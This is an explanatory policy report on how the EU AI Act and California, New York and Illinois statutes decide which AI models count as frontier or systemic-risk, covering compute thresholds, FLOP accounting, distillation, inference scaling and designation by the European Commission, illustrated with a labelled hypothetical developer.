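# Who Should Decide Whether an AI Capability Is Novel Enough for Special Oversight

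## What it means to treat an AI capability as novel

Special oversight of artificial intelligence (AI) means extra duties, such as risk assessment, outside testing, incident reporting or approval before release, on top of those for ordinary AI systems. Several governments, and the major AI developers in their own policies, reserve these duties for a small class of systems they regard as new or advanced enough to need them. Classification is deciding whether a given model, system or developer falls inside that class. By August 2026, the European Union and three US states (California, New York and Illinois) had such statutes for the most capable general-purpose models, meaning models that can competently do many distinct tasks. This count comes from *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* (2026), by Michelle Lopes Maldonado of the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank.

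### Why only some systems carry extra duties

Special oversight requires substantial work from developers. The EU's AI Act sets stricter rules for any "general-purpose AI model with systemic risk". Under *Article 55*, a company that provides such a model must evaluate it, including by adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make the model behave badly). It must also assess and reduce the risks of large-scale harm, report serious incidents, and protect the model and its hardware from cyberattack. California's SB 53 (2025), reproduced in the AGORA database, covers frontier models, which are those at or near the most advanced level. Their developers must publish a report with each new model and tell the state's Office of Emergency Services of any critical safety incident within 15 days. Developers with yearly revenue above $500 million must also write, publish and follow a framework for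 managing catastrophic risk.

The usual argument against imposing special oversight on every firm is proportion. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which the state's governor requested, argues that obligations should match the risk, so that firms have the means to comply and regulation does not curb innovation. Older laws also scale obligations. US wage law exempts businesses with revenue under $500,000 from record-keeping duties, and US banking law puts banks with $250 billion or more in assets under heightened scrutiny.

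For AI, the argument also depends on the premise that danger is concentrated in the most capable models. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, an article in a George Washington University law journal, argues that more capable models can do more harm in the wrong hands and are more likely to have dangerous abilities that nobody expected. California's legislature reasoned similarly when it sought warning of harms from "the very most advanced artificial intelligence systems" without burdening smaller companies behind the frontier. Bommasani and colleagues acknowledge that experts disagree about how likely the gravest harms are, so the case for special oversight rests on precaution as well as on harm already seen.

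### Three meanings of "novel"

*A Frugal AI Framework for India* (2026) reports that "frontier AI" still has no agreed definition. Regulators have used at least three ideas of novelty, which do not all cover the same systems.

A capability can be novel because no earlier system had it. This is closest to the ordinary meaning of the word, and it explains much of the worry, since nobody has seen such a capability in use or had reason to write a test for it. The European Commission, the EU's executive, gives a related reason in its questions and answers on *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act*: the most advanced models may pose novel risks because they push the state of the art. But the idea is awkward as a legal test, because someone would have to keep a record of everything earlier systems could do. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) points out that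 people often learn of capabilities only after a developer has trained the system, or even released it. None of the four statutes uses this idea as its test.

The AI Act compares a model with other models. *Recital 111*, one of the Act's explanatory paragraphs, defines high-impact capabilities as those that "match or exceed" the capabilities recorded in the most advanced models. A model can therefore qualify without doing anything new. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) counts as frontier any general-purpose model or system no more than a year behind the best on a broad set of benchmarks. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, similarly defines a frontier model as one that outperforms all others that have been in wide use for at least 12 months. Under either definition, a model can stop counting as frontier without changing, because other models improve. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance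 2026* (2026) adds that the boundary also shifts with the tools, permissions and operating environment a model is given.

Bank supervisors have used "novel" to describe activities that their existing methods might not cover well. In August 2023 the Federal Reserve's *Creation of Novel Activities Supervision Program* (2023) introduced closer examination of banks' cryptocurrency business and their technology-driven partnerships with non-banks, because existing supervision might not sufficiently address them. Bitcoin was already 14 years old, so cryptocurrency itself was hardly new. Two years later the Federal Reserve (2025) announced the programme's end, saying it had "strengthened its understanding" of the activities and their risks. It published no measure of that understanding with the announcement, so outsiders cannot tell whether it had learned enough or its priorities had changed.

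A capability loses each kind of novelty over time but may remain dangerous. Suppose that a model released in January 2026 leads every benchmark and can guide an amateur through making a pathogen. In February 2027 a second developer releases a model that exactly matches it. The first model has by then been in wide use for 13 months, long enough that the Forum's definition requires a frontier model to outperform it. The second model does not, so it is not a frontier model, even though it gives an amateur the same help. The threat may even have grown, because under Recital 110 of the AI Act systemic risk increases with a model's reach as well as its capabilities, and old capabilities tend to be cheap and widespread.

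There is still a serious argument for letting the label lapse. The European Commission expects the class of systemic-risk models to change, partly because society may adapt to more advanced models. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* makes the related point that careful development at the frontier can allow time to build defences before a capability spreads. Much depends on whether the defence arrives in time, which is easier with a software patch that can reach millions of machines in days than with a vaccine, which takes far longer.

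California's SB 53 addresses part of the problem. Its definition of catastrophic risk excludes information that is publicly available from a source other than a foundation model (the statute's term for a broadly trained, adaptable model), so dangerous help is not excluded merely because an earlier model also provided it. But the legislature also found that models behind the frontier may one day pose significant catastrophic risk, which may require another law.

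A capability can also be novel without being dangerous. *A Frugal AI Framework for India* notes that frontier models have solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. That result was clearly new, but it poses no direct threat. A regulator might still treat it as a sign of general ability that could be useful in weapons research. Definitions based on broad benchmarks depend on that inference, so they work badly for narrow systems. A specialised biology model could be dangerous yet score poorly on tests outside biology, and *Frontier AI Auditing* accepts that its own definition leaves out such systems.

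### The two errors and who pays for them

A rule that assigns special oversight to AI systems based on novelty will cover some harmless systems and miss some dangerous ones.

Maldonado describes over-inclusion as a "compliance tax" on developers whose models pose nothing like catastrophic risk. The burden falls first on developers, but their customers may later face higher prices or slower releases. Regulatory staff who read reports on harmless models also have less time for the others. Under-inclusion mostly harms people who had no part in the decision. California's lawmakers defined catastrophic risk in terms of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage.

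These costs also differ in how visible they are. A firm knows when a law burdens it and can complain immediately, whereas people who will be harmed by a system the law fails to cover do not yet know who they are. Legislators will therefore probably hear more about over-inclusion than its share of the total harm justifies. Moving a threshold reduces one error but increases the other. Reducing both requires a measure that tracks danger more closely. Even then, as Bommasani and colleagues observe, most risks vary continuously while a threshold cuts at one point, so two nearly identical models can land on opposite sides.

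### Methods of drawing the line

Five methods are in common use. A compute threshold applies a rule to any model whose training took more than a set amount of computation. Under designation, a public authority places a named model or firm under special oversight. A capability evaluation tests what a model can do, and safeguards follow if the model reaches a specified level of dangerous ability, called a capability threshold. A list of uses attaches duties to certain purposes, such as hiring, regardless of which model is used. Under self-declaration, the developer classifies its own system without an official checking it first.

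Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* compares it to the distance a car has travelled, rather than the car's speed. There is no agreed way to count it. Most estimates include only the final run of pre-training, the main phase, in which the model learns from a very large dataset. The AI Act also counts fine-tuning, the smaller rounds of training that follow, and the generation of synthetic data, which is training material that AI models produce.

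Distillation complicates any count of training compute. It means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one, which passes on ability with far less compute. Two models with similar capabilities can therefore have very different compute totals.

The methods can also be used at different times. A developer can estimate training compute before training starts, but it can evaluate a model only once the model exists and observe the effects on the public only after release. Bommasani and colleagues conclude that a law can hardly require a developer to handle training data carefully if the developer discovers only after deployment that it is covered.

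### Rules and standards

In legal terms, a fixed number is also a rule, while a test that depends on an official's judgement is a standard. Lawmakers settle the content of a rule in advance, whereas an adjudicator works out the content of a standard after someone has acted. For example, a speed limit of 50 kilometres an hour is a rule, and a duty to drive at a reasonable speed is a standard. Kaplow (1992) argued in *Rules Versus Standards* that rules typically cost more to create, but standards cost more to use, both for people deciding how to act and for whoever later judges their conduct. He added that people's behaviour is more likely to reflect a rule when they can cheaply work out how it applies to them.

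A compute threshold has most of the advantages of a rule. A developer can check it before spending money on training, and *Frontier AI Auditing* acknowledges that imperfect proxies are often easier to administer and more predictable for companies. But a threshold is rigid, and if it is wrong, it stays wrong until somebody amends it. An official who judges whether a model matches the best existing models can consider new evidence, but this process is slow, and the developer knows more about the model than the official does and has good reason to dispute the judgement.

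Kaplow's comparison of rules and standards suggests that a rule is worth drafting when it will govern many similar cases, because lawmakers only have to draft it once. Frontier models are few and differ from one another, which favours a standard. But developers need to know early whether a model will be covered, and a rule makes that easier. The AI Act uses both. Its criterion, high-impact capabilities, is a standard, and under Article 51 the law presumes that a model meets this standard if its training used more than 10^25 FLOP. The presumption is rebuttable, so the classification holds unless the developer proves it wrong.

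Maldonado sees no strong technical basis for the figures now in law. If that is right, legislators made their rules easier to write by skipping the research that good rules require, and some models will be misclassified as a result.

### Five decisions inside one

Each of these regimes divides the decision among several roles: writing the criterion, measuring the system, applying the criterion to the case, hearing challenges, and possibly changing the criterion.

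In a hypothetical example, a company called Larkfield sells a model called Heron in Europe and California. Larkfield used 8 × 10^24 operations for pre-training, 3 × 10^24 for synthetic data and 1 × 10^24 for fine-tuning, a total of 1.2 × 10^25.

The EU's legislators set both the compute threshold, 10^25 operations, and the method of counting. Heron exceeds the threshold only because that method counts cumulative training compute rather than pre-training alone. California's legislature set a threshold ten times higher, 10^26, and Heron is far below it.

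Larkfield measures the total in both places, since it holds the training records. An outsider could check that total only by monitoring the computers Larkfield used.

The two regimes differ in who applies the criterion. In Europe, Larkfield must notify the Commission, which can also designate a model under Article 52 without having been notified. In California, Larkfield compares its own total with the statutory threshold, and no agency confirms the result. Bommasani and colleagues warn that a policy may fail in practice if the regulated company alone determines whether it is covered.

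Larkfield might object that Heron is a mediocre model whose training wasted compute. In Europe, it would first make that argument to the Commission, the same body that classifies the model. California makes no classification decision that Larkfield could appeal, and a dispute would probably reach a court only if the state sought a penalty.

The Commission can itself amend the European figure. If it raised the figure to 2 × 10^25, the presumption would no longer cover Heron, even though Heron had not changed. California's Department of Technology must recommend by January 2027, and every year after, whether to update the state's definitions, but the legislature would have to pass any change. The department must consider, among other things, whether anyone besides the developer can verify who is covered.

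A frontier safety policy is a developer's published set of rules on which capabilities trigger which safeguards. Such a policy can leave all five decisions with one company. SB 53 requires large developers to publish these rules but lets them define their own capability thresholds. If they materially change the rules, they have 30 days to publish the new version and justify the change.

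## Compute thresholds

### Counting the operations

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) describe two ways to estimate how many operations went into training a model. One starts from the hardware. The developer multiplies the number of chips (N), the time they ran in seconds (L), the peak speed of each chip in operations per second (H) and the average share of that peak the chips reached (U):

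C = N × L × H × U

In the guidelines' example, training an unnamed image generator took 200,000 hours of chip time, or 720 million seconds. At a peak of 300 trillion operations per second and 50% utilisation, the training used about 10^23 FLOP.

The other method starts from the model and its data:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

P is the number of parameters, the numerical values that training adjusts. D is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training data. The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token, about two to make a prediction and about four to work out how the parameter should change.

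Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model from Meta (anyone can download its parameters), has 405 billion parameters and was trained on 15.6 trillion tokens. The formula gives 6 × 405 billion × 15.6 trillion, or about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, uses only 37 billion of its parameters for each token, so only those enter the formula. It was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, so its total is about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, less than a tenth of Llama's.

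Both figures are approximations and cover only pre-training. The European Commission accepts any method that a developer judges accurate to within 30%. A developer that honestly reports 8 × 10^24 may therefore have used as much as 1.04 × 10^25, which is above the EU's main threshold.

### The lines in law

The EU uses two compute thresholds. The European Commission generally treats a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language, or images or video from text. This threshold is only indicative. A model trained with 10^24 FLOP that can only transcribe speech does not count as general-purpose, because it is too narrow. The law presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses systemic risk, although the developer can contest this.

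The three US states use the same, higher threshold. California's SB 53, as reproduced by AGORA, defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 operations, including the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) or other material modification by the developer. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), which rewrote the state's RAISE Act, and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) have the same definition. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* calls the three sets of definitions "materially identical". New York's governor signed that state's law on March 27, 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, and Illinois's governor signed SB 315 on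 July 6, 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. Both laws take effect on January 1, 2027.

Llama 3.1 405B is thus above the EU's 10^25 and below the states' 10^26, while DeepSeek-V3 is below both.

The states reserve their heavier duties for "large frontier developers", which must also have had more than $500 million in revenue, together with their affiliates, in the previous calendar year. New York's original version, the State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), instead applied to developers that had spent more than $100 million on compute for frontier models. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* describes the switch to revenue as a narrowing of the law. The change matters most for companies with billions from investors and nothing yet to sell, which no longer count as large developers. *Congress moves at tech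 pace*, a commentary on federal bills, found that an earlier federal draft would have let such companies train frontier models without any duties. The state laws avoid this because their basic reporting duties apply to every developer above the 10^26 threshold.

### Where the numbers came from

To set the 10^23 threshold, the European Commission estimated the training compute of eight models with roughly a billion parameters and found totals from 7.5 × 10^22 to 6.5 × 10^23. It chose that size because a recital of the AI Act suggests that models with at least a billion parameters, trained on large amounts of data, should count as general-purpose. The Commission had proposed a different figure in its public consultation, but changed it after deciding that some of its reference models, which academics and non-profits had built for research, were unrepresentative. The estimates indicate how much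 compute it takes to train a typical billion-parameter model, but the premise that a billion parameters makes a model general comes from the legislators.

President Biden's Executive Order 14110, since revoked, used 10^26 as a threshold for reporting to the federal government. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, combined that threshold with a training cost of more than $100 million, and SB 53 later kept the threshold but dropped the cost requirement. In *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, Pistillo and Villalobos (2025) found no existing model above 10^26 in the public data at the end of 2024, and fewer than 20 organisations with a model above 10^25. The American threshold was therefore initially set for the next generation of models. Maldonado's complaint that the figures in law lack a strong technical basis applies more to 10^25 and 10^26 than to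 10^23, which at least rests on a published calculation.

### The case for compute

The standard defence of compute as a measure is that it correlates with capability and risk, developers can measure it early, and outsiders can verify it. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (Casper, Bailey and Schreier, 2025) draws on earlier work by Heim and Koessler for this defence.

Developers can measure compute early because a large training run ties up thousands of chips for weeks or months, which they have to budget for in advance. The AI Act relies on this when it requires a developer to give notice within two weeks of learning that a model will cross the threshold. The state definitions likewise cover a developer that has begun training a model and intends to use enough compute to meet their thresholds.

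Compute is also easy to estimate, since the second formula needs only two numbers that any developer knows. A cloud provider can calculate an upper limit without seeing a customer's code, because it knows how many chips the customer rented and for how long. If a customer rents 10,000 chips for 30 days, each with a peak speed of 10^15 operations per second, it can use at most 2.6 × 10^25 operations. However, the provider cannot easily tell whether the chips were training a model or running one, and the method fails if the developer owns its data centres or divides a run among several providers.

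The threshold also exempts small organisations without a separate rule. Pistillo and Villalobos cite an estimate of about $100 million for a training run of 10^26 operations, more than almost any university or start-up can afford.

In 2025 Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI training runs, and writers from Google DeepMind published a critique of compute thresholds. They still expected new capabilities to keep appearing first among the models with the most compute, and suggested using compute to identify which models deserve scrutiny, not to predict exactly what those models can do. On this view, a threshold that catches some harmless models does little damage if a closer examination follows. A dangerous model below the threshold is a greater problem because nobody is required to examine it.

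### More ability from each operation

Developers keep finding better architectures, cleaner data and more efficient training methods, so the compute needed for a given ability falls over time. If it halved every year, an ability that takes 2 × 10^26 operations in 2026 would take 5 × 10^25 in 2028. That is half the states' threshold, so a model with that ability would no longer count as a frontier model. Epoch AI considers this part of the problem manageable, since legislators could periodically adjust the threshold. It is more worried about changes in the training process that make the same compute total mean different things for different models.

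Reinforcement learning after pre-training is the clearest case of a large capability gain from relatively little extra training compute. Developers use it to produce "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before answering. OpenAI's o1-high scored 77% on GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions, while its earlier model GPT-4o scored 48%. Epoch AI estimates that the extra training used less than 10% of GPT-4o's pre-training compute. Both that figure and the assumption that o1 was built on GPT-4o are guesses, and some of the gain comes from o1-high using more compute on each answer. The comparison is cleaner for DeepSeek's R1-Zero, whose score on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, rose from 10% to 71% during reinforcement learning that used about a fifth as much compute as the base model's pre-training.

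The state laws count the compute used for reinforcement learning, but they give it the same weight as pre-training compute. If two models each took 9 × 10^25 operations, and one developer used them all for pre-training while the other used a third for reinforcement learning, the laws would treat the models as equal, although the second would probably reason much better. A regulator could give reinforcement learning extra weight, but nobody knows how much, and the right amount may depend on how strong the model was beforehand.

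A separate limit for each stage would avoid the need for weights. Ruiloba Portilla (2026), in *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, describes such a proposal from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that wants an international halt to the development of superintelligence. The proposal would prohibit training runs above 10^24 operations and post-training above 10^23. These limits are far stricter than any in current law and serve a different purpose, but legislators could use the same structure with higher numbers.

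### Synthetic data and reward models

Many developers now train on synthetic data, which is text that other AI models have written. Microsoft relied on it unusually heavily for phi-4, and Epoch AI estimates the compute for generating it at about a quarter of the model's pre-training budget. The state definitions do not mention synthetic data. The European Commission counts the compute used to generate it, including for text the developer discards. If a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10, it must count the compute for all 100.

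Publicly accessible synthetic data is exempt because developers may be unable to distinguish it from other text on the internet. That is reasonable for text a developer finds online, but it may also reward developers for publishing their own. Heron, the hypothetical model from the previous section, used 1.2 × 10^25 operations, including 3 × 10^24 for synthetic data. If Larkfield had put that data online, it might have helped other researchers, but it would also have reduced Heron's total to 9 × 10^24, below the EU threshold, without making the model any safer.

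Reward models raise a similar problem, because the Commission leaves the compute used to train them out of the total. They score another model's answers during reinforcement learning, and better scoring usually produces a better model. Epoch AI notes that OpenAI's researchers partly credited reward models for their gold-medal result at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad.

### Whether the teacher's compute counts

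Distillation can further weaken the link between training compute and capability. The amount of compute it saves depends on the technique, and published figures vary widely. Epoch AI cites DistilBERT, an early language model that kept 97% of its teacher's performance with 3% of the teacher's training compute. Pistillo and Villalobos report another experiment in which distilled models matched ordinary ones with 60% less compute, and they use a tenfold saving as their working upper estimate.

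When developers train a student model on text generated by a teacher model, the European Commission does not require them to count the compute used to train the teacher. Suppose that Larkfield trains a teacher with 400 billion parameters, using 5 × 10^25 operations, and never sells it. The teacher generates 2 trillion tokens of text, which takes 1.6 × 10^24 operations at two per parameter per token. A student with 30 billion parameters then trains on 10 trillion tokens, including the teacher's 2 trillion, which takes another 1.8 × 10^24 operations. The student's official total is 3.4 × 10^24, about a third of the EU threshold. Including the teacher's training would raise it to 5.3 × 10^25, more than five times the threshold.

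New York considered closing this gap. The original State Senate bill covered any model distilled from a frontier model if the compute used for the distilled model itself cost more than $5 million. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* confirms that the final version leaves distilled models out, which brought New York into line with California.

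There are practical reasons not to count the teacher's training compute. If the teacher belongs to another company that keeps this figure secret, the student's developer cannot calculate the total. Distillation is also cheap enough for small teams, so a rule that always counted the teacher's compute could cover thousands of minor models. New York's $5 million spending floor dealt with most of the second objection. A developer can calculate its own spending. It would still have to know whether the teacher was a frontier model, but the largest developers mostly distil from their own models.

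A developer that keeps a teacher model off the market can avoid less regulation in California than in the EU. SB 53 applies to anyone who has trained a frontier model, so a developer still has duties if it trains a teacher with more than 10^26 operations and only uses it internally. A large developer's duties include reporting its assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. However, developers do not have to publish the report for the student model that they would for a frontier model.

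### Compute spent on answers

All of these laws measure the compute used before release. A model can also use more compute after release, during inference, when it answers requests. For example, it might write out a longer chain of reasoning, or produce many answers and choose the best.

Ruiloba Portilla measured how far inference can replace training. To score 70% on GPQA Diamond, models in the 10^25 class needed about 111,000 tokens, while those in the 10^24 class needed about 1.6 million. Ruiloba Portilla says that replacing one order of magnitude of training takes 1.4 orders of magnitude more inference, or about 25 times as much, but these token counts differ by a factor of only about 14. If the factor of 14 is right, replacing training takes less inference than the analysis suggests.

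Longer reasoning also has limits. Performance levelled off after a certain number of tokens in every period that Ruiloba Portilla examined, and models with more training compute scored higher at any given budget. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, which had about nine times the training compute of gpt-oss-20b, did better throughout, but the gain from extra tokens varied by task. The larger model gained five times as much from each extra token on a scientific programming test, while the smaller one gained more on a test of tool use. A model far below the threshold is therefore unlikely to match the frontier on the hardest tasks through longer reasoning alone, but one slightly below it could make up the difference.

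In *The Inference Gap*, Caparelli Piochi is more pessimistic and cites DeepSeek-R1, which matched the reported performance of OpenAI's o1 after only about 3.5 × 10^24 operations of training. This is strong evidence against using 10^25 operations as a proxy for capability. It is weaker evidence about inference, because the comparison does not separate the effect of inference from those of R1's extensive reinforcement learning and efficient base model.

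Caparelli Piochi proposes that developers declare the largest reasoning budget a customer can select and test for dangerous capabilities at that budget. This can work when the developer runs the model on its own servers, but users of an open-weight model can set any budget they can afford. Pistillo and Villalobos point out that high inference costs discourage mass use, but someone trying to design a single weapon may need only a few expensive answers.

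Tools also let a model do more without further training. A model with a web browser, a programming environment and access to databases can do things that the bare model cannot, and no method of counting training compute would measure the difference. Epoch AI gives the example of Claude Code, which turns Anthropic's Claude models into much more capable programming assistants.

### Avoidance and ordinary engineering

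A developer could use most of these techniques to evade a threshold, and Pistillo and Villalobos describe how in detail. A company might stop a training run just below the threshold and call the rest of the training fine-tuning. It might train a large model in secret and sell only a distilled version. It might also expand a small trained model by adding new parameters and training only those, which saves 20% to 76% of the compute.

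These descriptions of what a developer could do do not establish that any developer has done it. Companies also have commercial reasons to make the same choices. Smaller models are cheaper and faster to run, and Epoch AI notes that Meta distilled two of its Llama 4 models from a larger one called Behemoth. Ruiloba Portilla finds that models are also shrinking by about 40% a year relative to the size that would make the best use of their training compute, which makes sense for a company that expects to answer billions of requests.

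A developer's reason for distilling a model matters for enforcement, since a penalty can deter evasion but has no effect on a company that would have built the same model anyway. The reason matters less for safety, because a distilled model that gives expert help with a pathogen is equally dangerous whether its developer wanted to avoid the law or to cut its electricity costs. A rule that depended on intent would also be hard to apply, as a developer could nearly always cite costs.

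Laws can still prevent some deliberate avoidance. The state definitions count later fine-tuning, so developers cannot avoid a threshold by interrupting a training run. The European Commission requires developers that build on existing parameters to count the compute that produced them, which prevents a developer from expanding a model and reporting only the final stage. Casper and colleagues suggest treating companies that formally collaborate on a model as one developer, so that they cannot split the total.

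Ordinary engineering is harder to address because its effect on the compute total may be legitimate. Casper and colleagues quote the economist Jón Danielsson: "Any statistical relationship will break down when used for policy purposes." The relationship between compute and capability is already weakening for commercial reasons, before regulators have much experience enforcing a threshold.

### How many models cross each line

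Epoch AI has identified 33 models trained with at least 10^25 FLOP of compute, counting only those publicly disclosed. Many developers no longer publish the details needed to calculate training compute, so Epoch AI estimates it for some models from their benchmark scores. This is reasonable for a count, but these estimates cannot be used as evidence that compute predicts capability, because they are based on that assumption.

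*Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* forecasts that between 103 and 306 models will exceed 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028. Epoch AI projects that the number above 10^26 FLOP will grow from a few in 2025 to more than 200 by 2030. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*, written after Illinois passed its law in mid-2026, still put the number above 10^26 at "only a handful" but cited a projection of about 30 by 2027. Reaching 30 would require very rapid growth in a few months, so either the projection was too high or the public count was too low.

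More models above the threshold do not necessarily mean more regulated companies, since one developer may release several versions. But Epoch AI warns that the 10^26 threshold could become difficult to operate within a few years. By 2030, a fixed threshold that selected the next generation of models in 2024 would include many that are no longer remarkable, while better training methods let increasingly capable models stay below it.

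### Better accounting

Much of the disagreement about compute thresholds is over which compute to count. Casper and colleagues propose counting all the compute a developer uses on a project, with a few exceptions. The Commission's rules are narrower, and the state laws give much less detail about what to count.

| Compute spent on | European Commission | Casper and colleagues | State laws |
|---|---|---|---|
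| Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | Include | Include | Include |
| Generating private synthetic data | Include | Include | Not mentioned |
| Training the developer's own teacher model | Exclude | Include | Not mentioned |
| Training reward models | Exclude | Include | Not mentioned |
| Abandoned versions of the model | Exclude if only people learned from them | Include | Not mentioned |
| Work that only reduces risks to society | Exclude safety testing | Exclude | Not mentioned |

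Casper and colleagues would let developers leave free, open resources made by others out of their compute totals, because the compute used to make them is often impossible to trace. They suggest still counting anything the developer itself released in roughly the previous six months. Otherwise a company could publish a half-finished model, download it again and start counting from zero. This would also prevent Larkfield from reducing Heron's total by publishing its synthetic data shortly before training.

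Casper and colleagues also want separate thresholds for compute and for cost. Data written by people is expensive but requires no compute, while machine-generated data is cheap but requires a lot of it, so a developer that minimises one is likely to increase the other. The method of counting costs also matters. DeepSeek-V3's developer reported direct costs of less than $6 million, but Casper and colleagues point out that this excluded the cost of DeepSeek-R1, from which V3 had learned through distillation. To discourage such omissions, they would require an itemised report that an auditor could check.

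This approach would close more gaps than the Commission's, but it would create more paperwork and more disputes. A large company's research rarely belongs to one project, so somebody would have to decide how much of a shared experiment's compute to count towards each model. Casper and colleagues accept that some ambiguity is inevitable and rely on the itemised report to reveal it.

Pistillo and Villalobos prefer specific adjustments, such as counting fine-tuning only when it exceeds 15% of the original training compute. The figure comes from a published scaling law, an equation that relates a model's errors in predicting text to its compute. According to the equation, a 2% improvement, about the smallest that stands out from random variation, takes 14.4% more compute, which they round up. They want to exclude the many minor changes that users make to open models. The EU has a separate test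 for such changes, based on one third of the original compute.

The 15% rule does not fit reasoning models well. It is based on how models improve during pre-training, but Epoch AI estimates that o1's large gains took less than 10% extra compute, so the rule would not count that training. Pistillo and Villalobos cite a fine-tuning method that produces large improvements with 0.1% to 1% of pre-training compute, though they treat it as an exception.

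Pistillo and Villalobos offer two ways to cover distilled models. A law could cover every student model whose teacher was above the threshold, or it could lower the threshold tenfold for student models, to 10^24 operations in the EU and 10^25 in the United States. The lower threshold is easier to administer, because the developer needs to know only its own total. It would also have added few organisations at the time, since fewer than 40 had a model above 10^24 at the end of 2024. But they acknowledge that the number could rise quickly. A small team can build a distilled model, as the six people who built Orca did using GPT-4 and ChatGPT.

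Their treatment of inference is more ambitious. If a developer runs a model with far more inference compute than is normal for its size, they would add the equivalent training compute to the model's total. A model trained with 10^24 operations that uses a thousand times the normal amount for each answer might count as 10^26. By their estimates, extra inference can usually replace a factor of about 100 in training compute before performance levels off, but in mathematics and programming it can replace a factor of 1,000 to 10,000. The same model could therefore be above the threshold when used for programming and below it when used for writing fiction, and its classification could change whenever the developer changed its inference settings.

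### Thresholds relative to the largest training run

Another response to a growing number of models is to let the threshold move. A law could cover every model trained with at least a tenth as much compute as the largest run so far. If the largest run used 5 × 10^26 operations, the threshold would be 5 × 10^25. If another developer then completed a run of 2 × 10^27, the threshold would rise to 2 × 10^26 without any action by the legislature.

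A threshold that rises with the largest training runs would keep the number of regulated models more stable and focus attention on the leading developers, which suits laws such as SB 53 that aim to inform the public about the frontier. It would still largely miss capability gains from efficiency, distillation and inference. It could also widen those gaps in coverage, because the threshold would rise while efficient developers needed less and less compute to reach the same abilities.

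It also would not reliably track danger. In the example, a model trained with 10^26 operations would lose its special oversight once a competitor finished a larger one, even though its abilities had not changed. One exceptionally large and wasteful training run might release most of an industry from its duties.

A relative threshold also lacks some of the predictability that made compute attractive. A developer would have to know how much compute its competitors had used, which is often secret, and the threshold could move while its own model was still in training. A regulator could reduce this uncertainty by collecting the totals confidentially and announcing a threshold once a year for training runs that begin the following year. It could also set a minimum level of compute below which the duties never apply, and keep older models under oversight until someone has assessed whether they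 are still dangerous. With those additions, a relative threshold would be a reasonable way to choose which new models to examine first, but deciding when to stop watching an older model would still require evidence about what it can do.

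## Designation by a public authority

An authority that assesses models one at a time can consider evidence that a compute total leaves out, such as test results, the tools a model can use and its number of users. The EU's AI Act combines this approach with a compute threshold, and the European Commission's AI Office handles the technical work.

### Two routes into the class

Article 51 classifies a general-purpose model as having systemic risk if its capabilities are high-impact, meaning that they match or exceed those of the most advanced models, or if the European Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. The Commission confirms in its guidelines that this standard rises as the best models improve.

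The Act calls for "appropriate technical tools and methodologies" to determine whether a model has such capabilities, and leaves the Commission to specify them. The Commission had not done so when it published its guidelines in July 2025. Until it does, developers in practice apply a rule, although the legal test is a standard: they must notify the Commission only if training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP or if they make a large enough modification to a model that already has high-impact capabilities.

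Larkfield's distilled student model from the previous section has an official total of 3.4 × 10^24 FLOP, so Larkfield would have no duty to tell anyone about it, even if it matched the best models in the world. The Commission would have to find the model and designate it.

### Notice before training begins

The two-week deadline for notifying the Commission can fall before a model exists because, under the guidelines, developers should estimate the compute total before the main training run starts. If the estimate is above the threshold, the two weeks begin then. If it is below, the developer must keep monitoring the total for as long as the model is in use, since later training could push it over the threshold.

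The notice has to give the estimated compute to two significant figures and explain the method. For Heron, Larkfield would report 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, possibly months before there was a model to test.

If a developer does not notify the Commission that its model meets the condition, the Commission can designate the model only if it finds out another way. The special duties then apply from the moment the model met the condition, not from the date of the decision, and the Commission can also fine the developer for failing to notify.

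### Contesting the presumption

Larkfield can argue in its notification that Heron is an exception, but it bears the burden of proof. The Commission expects benchmark results, or forecasts of them if the model is unfinished, and strongly advises developers to describe the model's architecture, training data and expected use of tools. It then decides whether the arguments "manifestly" call the presumption into question, a demanding test. It also considers how far the model exceeds the threshold. Heron is only 20% above it, so Larkfield has a better chance than a developer whose model used ten times as much compute.

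If the Commission intends to reject the arguments, it must send Larkfield a draft decision, let the company respond and give it access to the file. The final decision must include reasons.

Larkfield might instead accept that Heron is among the most advanced models but point to filters that will stop it from answering questions about pathogens. The Commission does not accept safeguards, existing or planned, as grounds for an exemption. In its view, the model still poses risks that the developer must keep assessing, and the filters count towards the separate duty to reduce those risks. This seems right, because if Heron were exempt because of its filters, Larkfield would no longer have a duty under these rules to maintain them. The drawback is that a developer cannot leave the class by being careful, although a careful developer should find the duties easier to meet.

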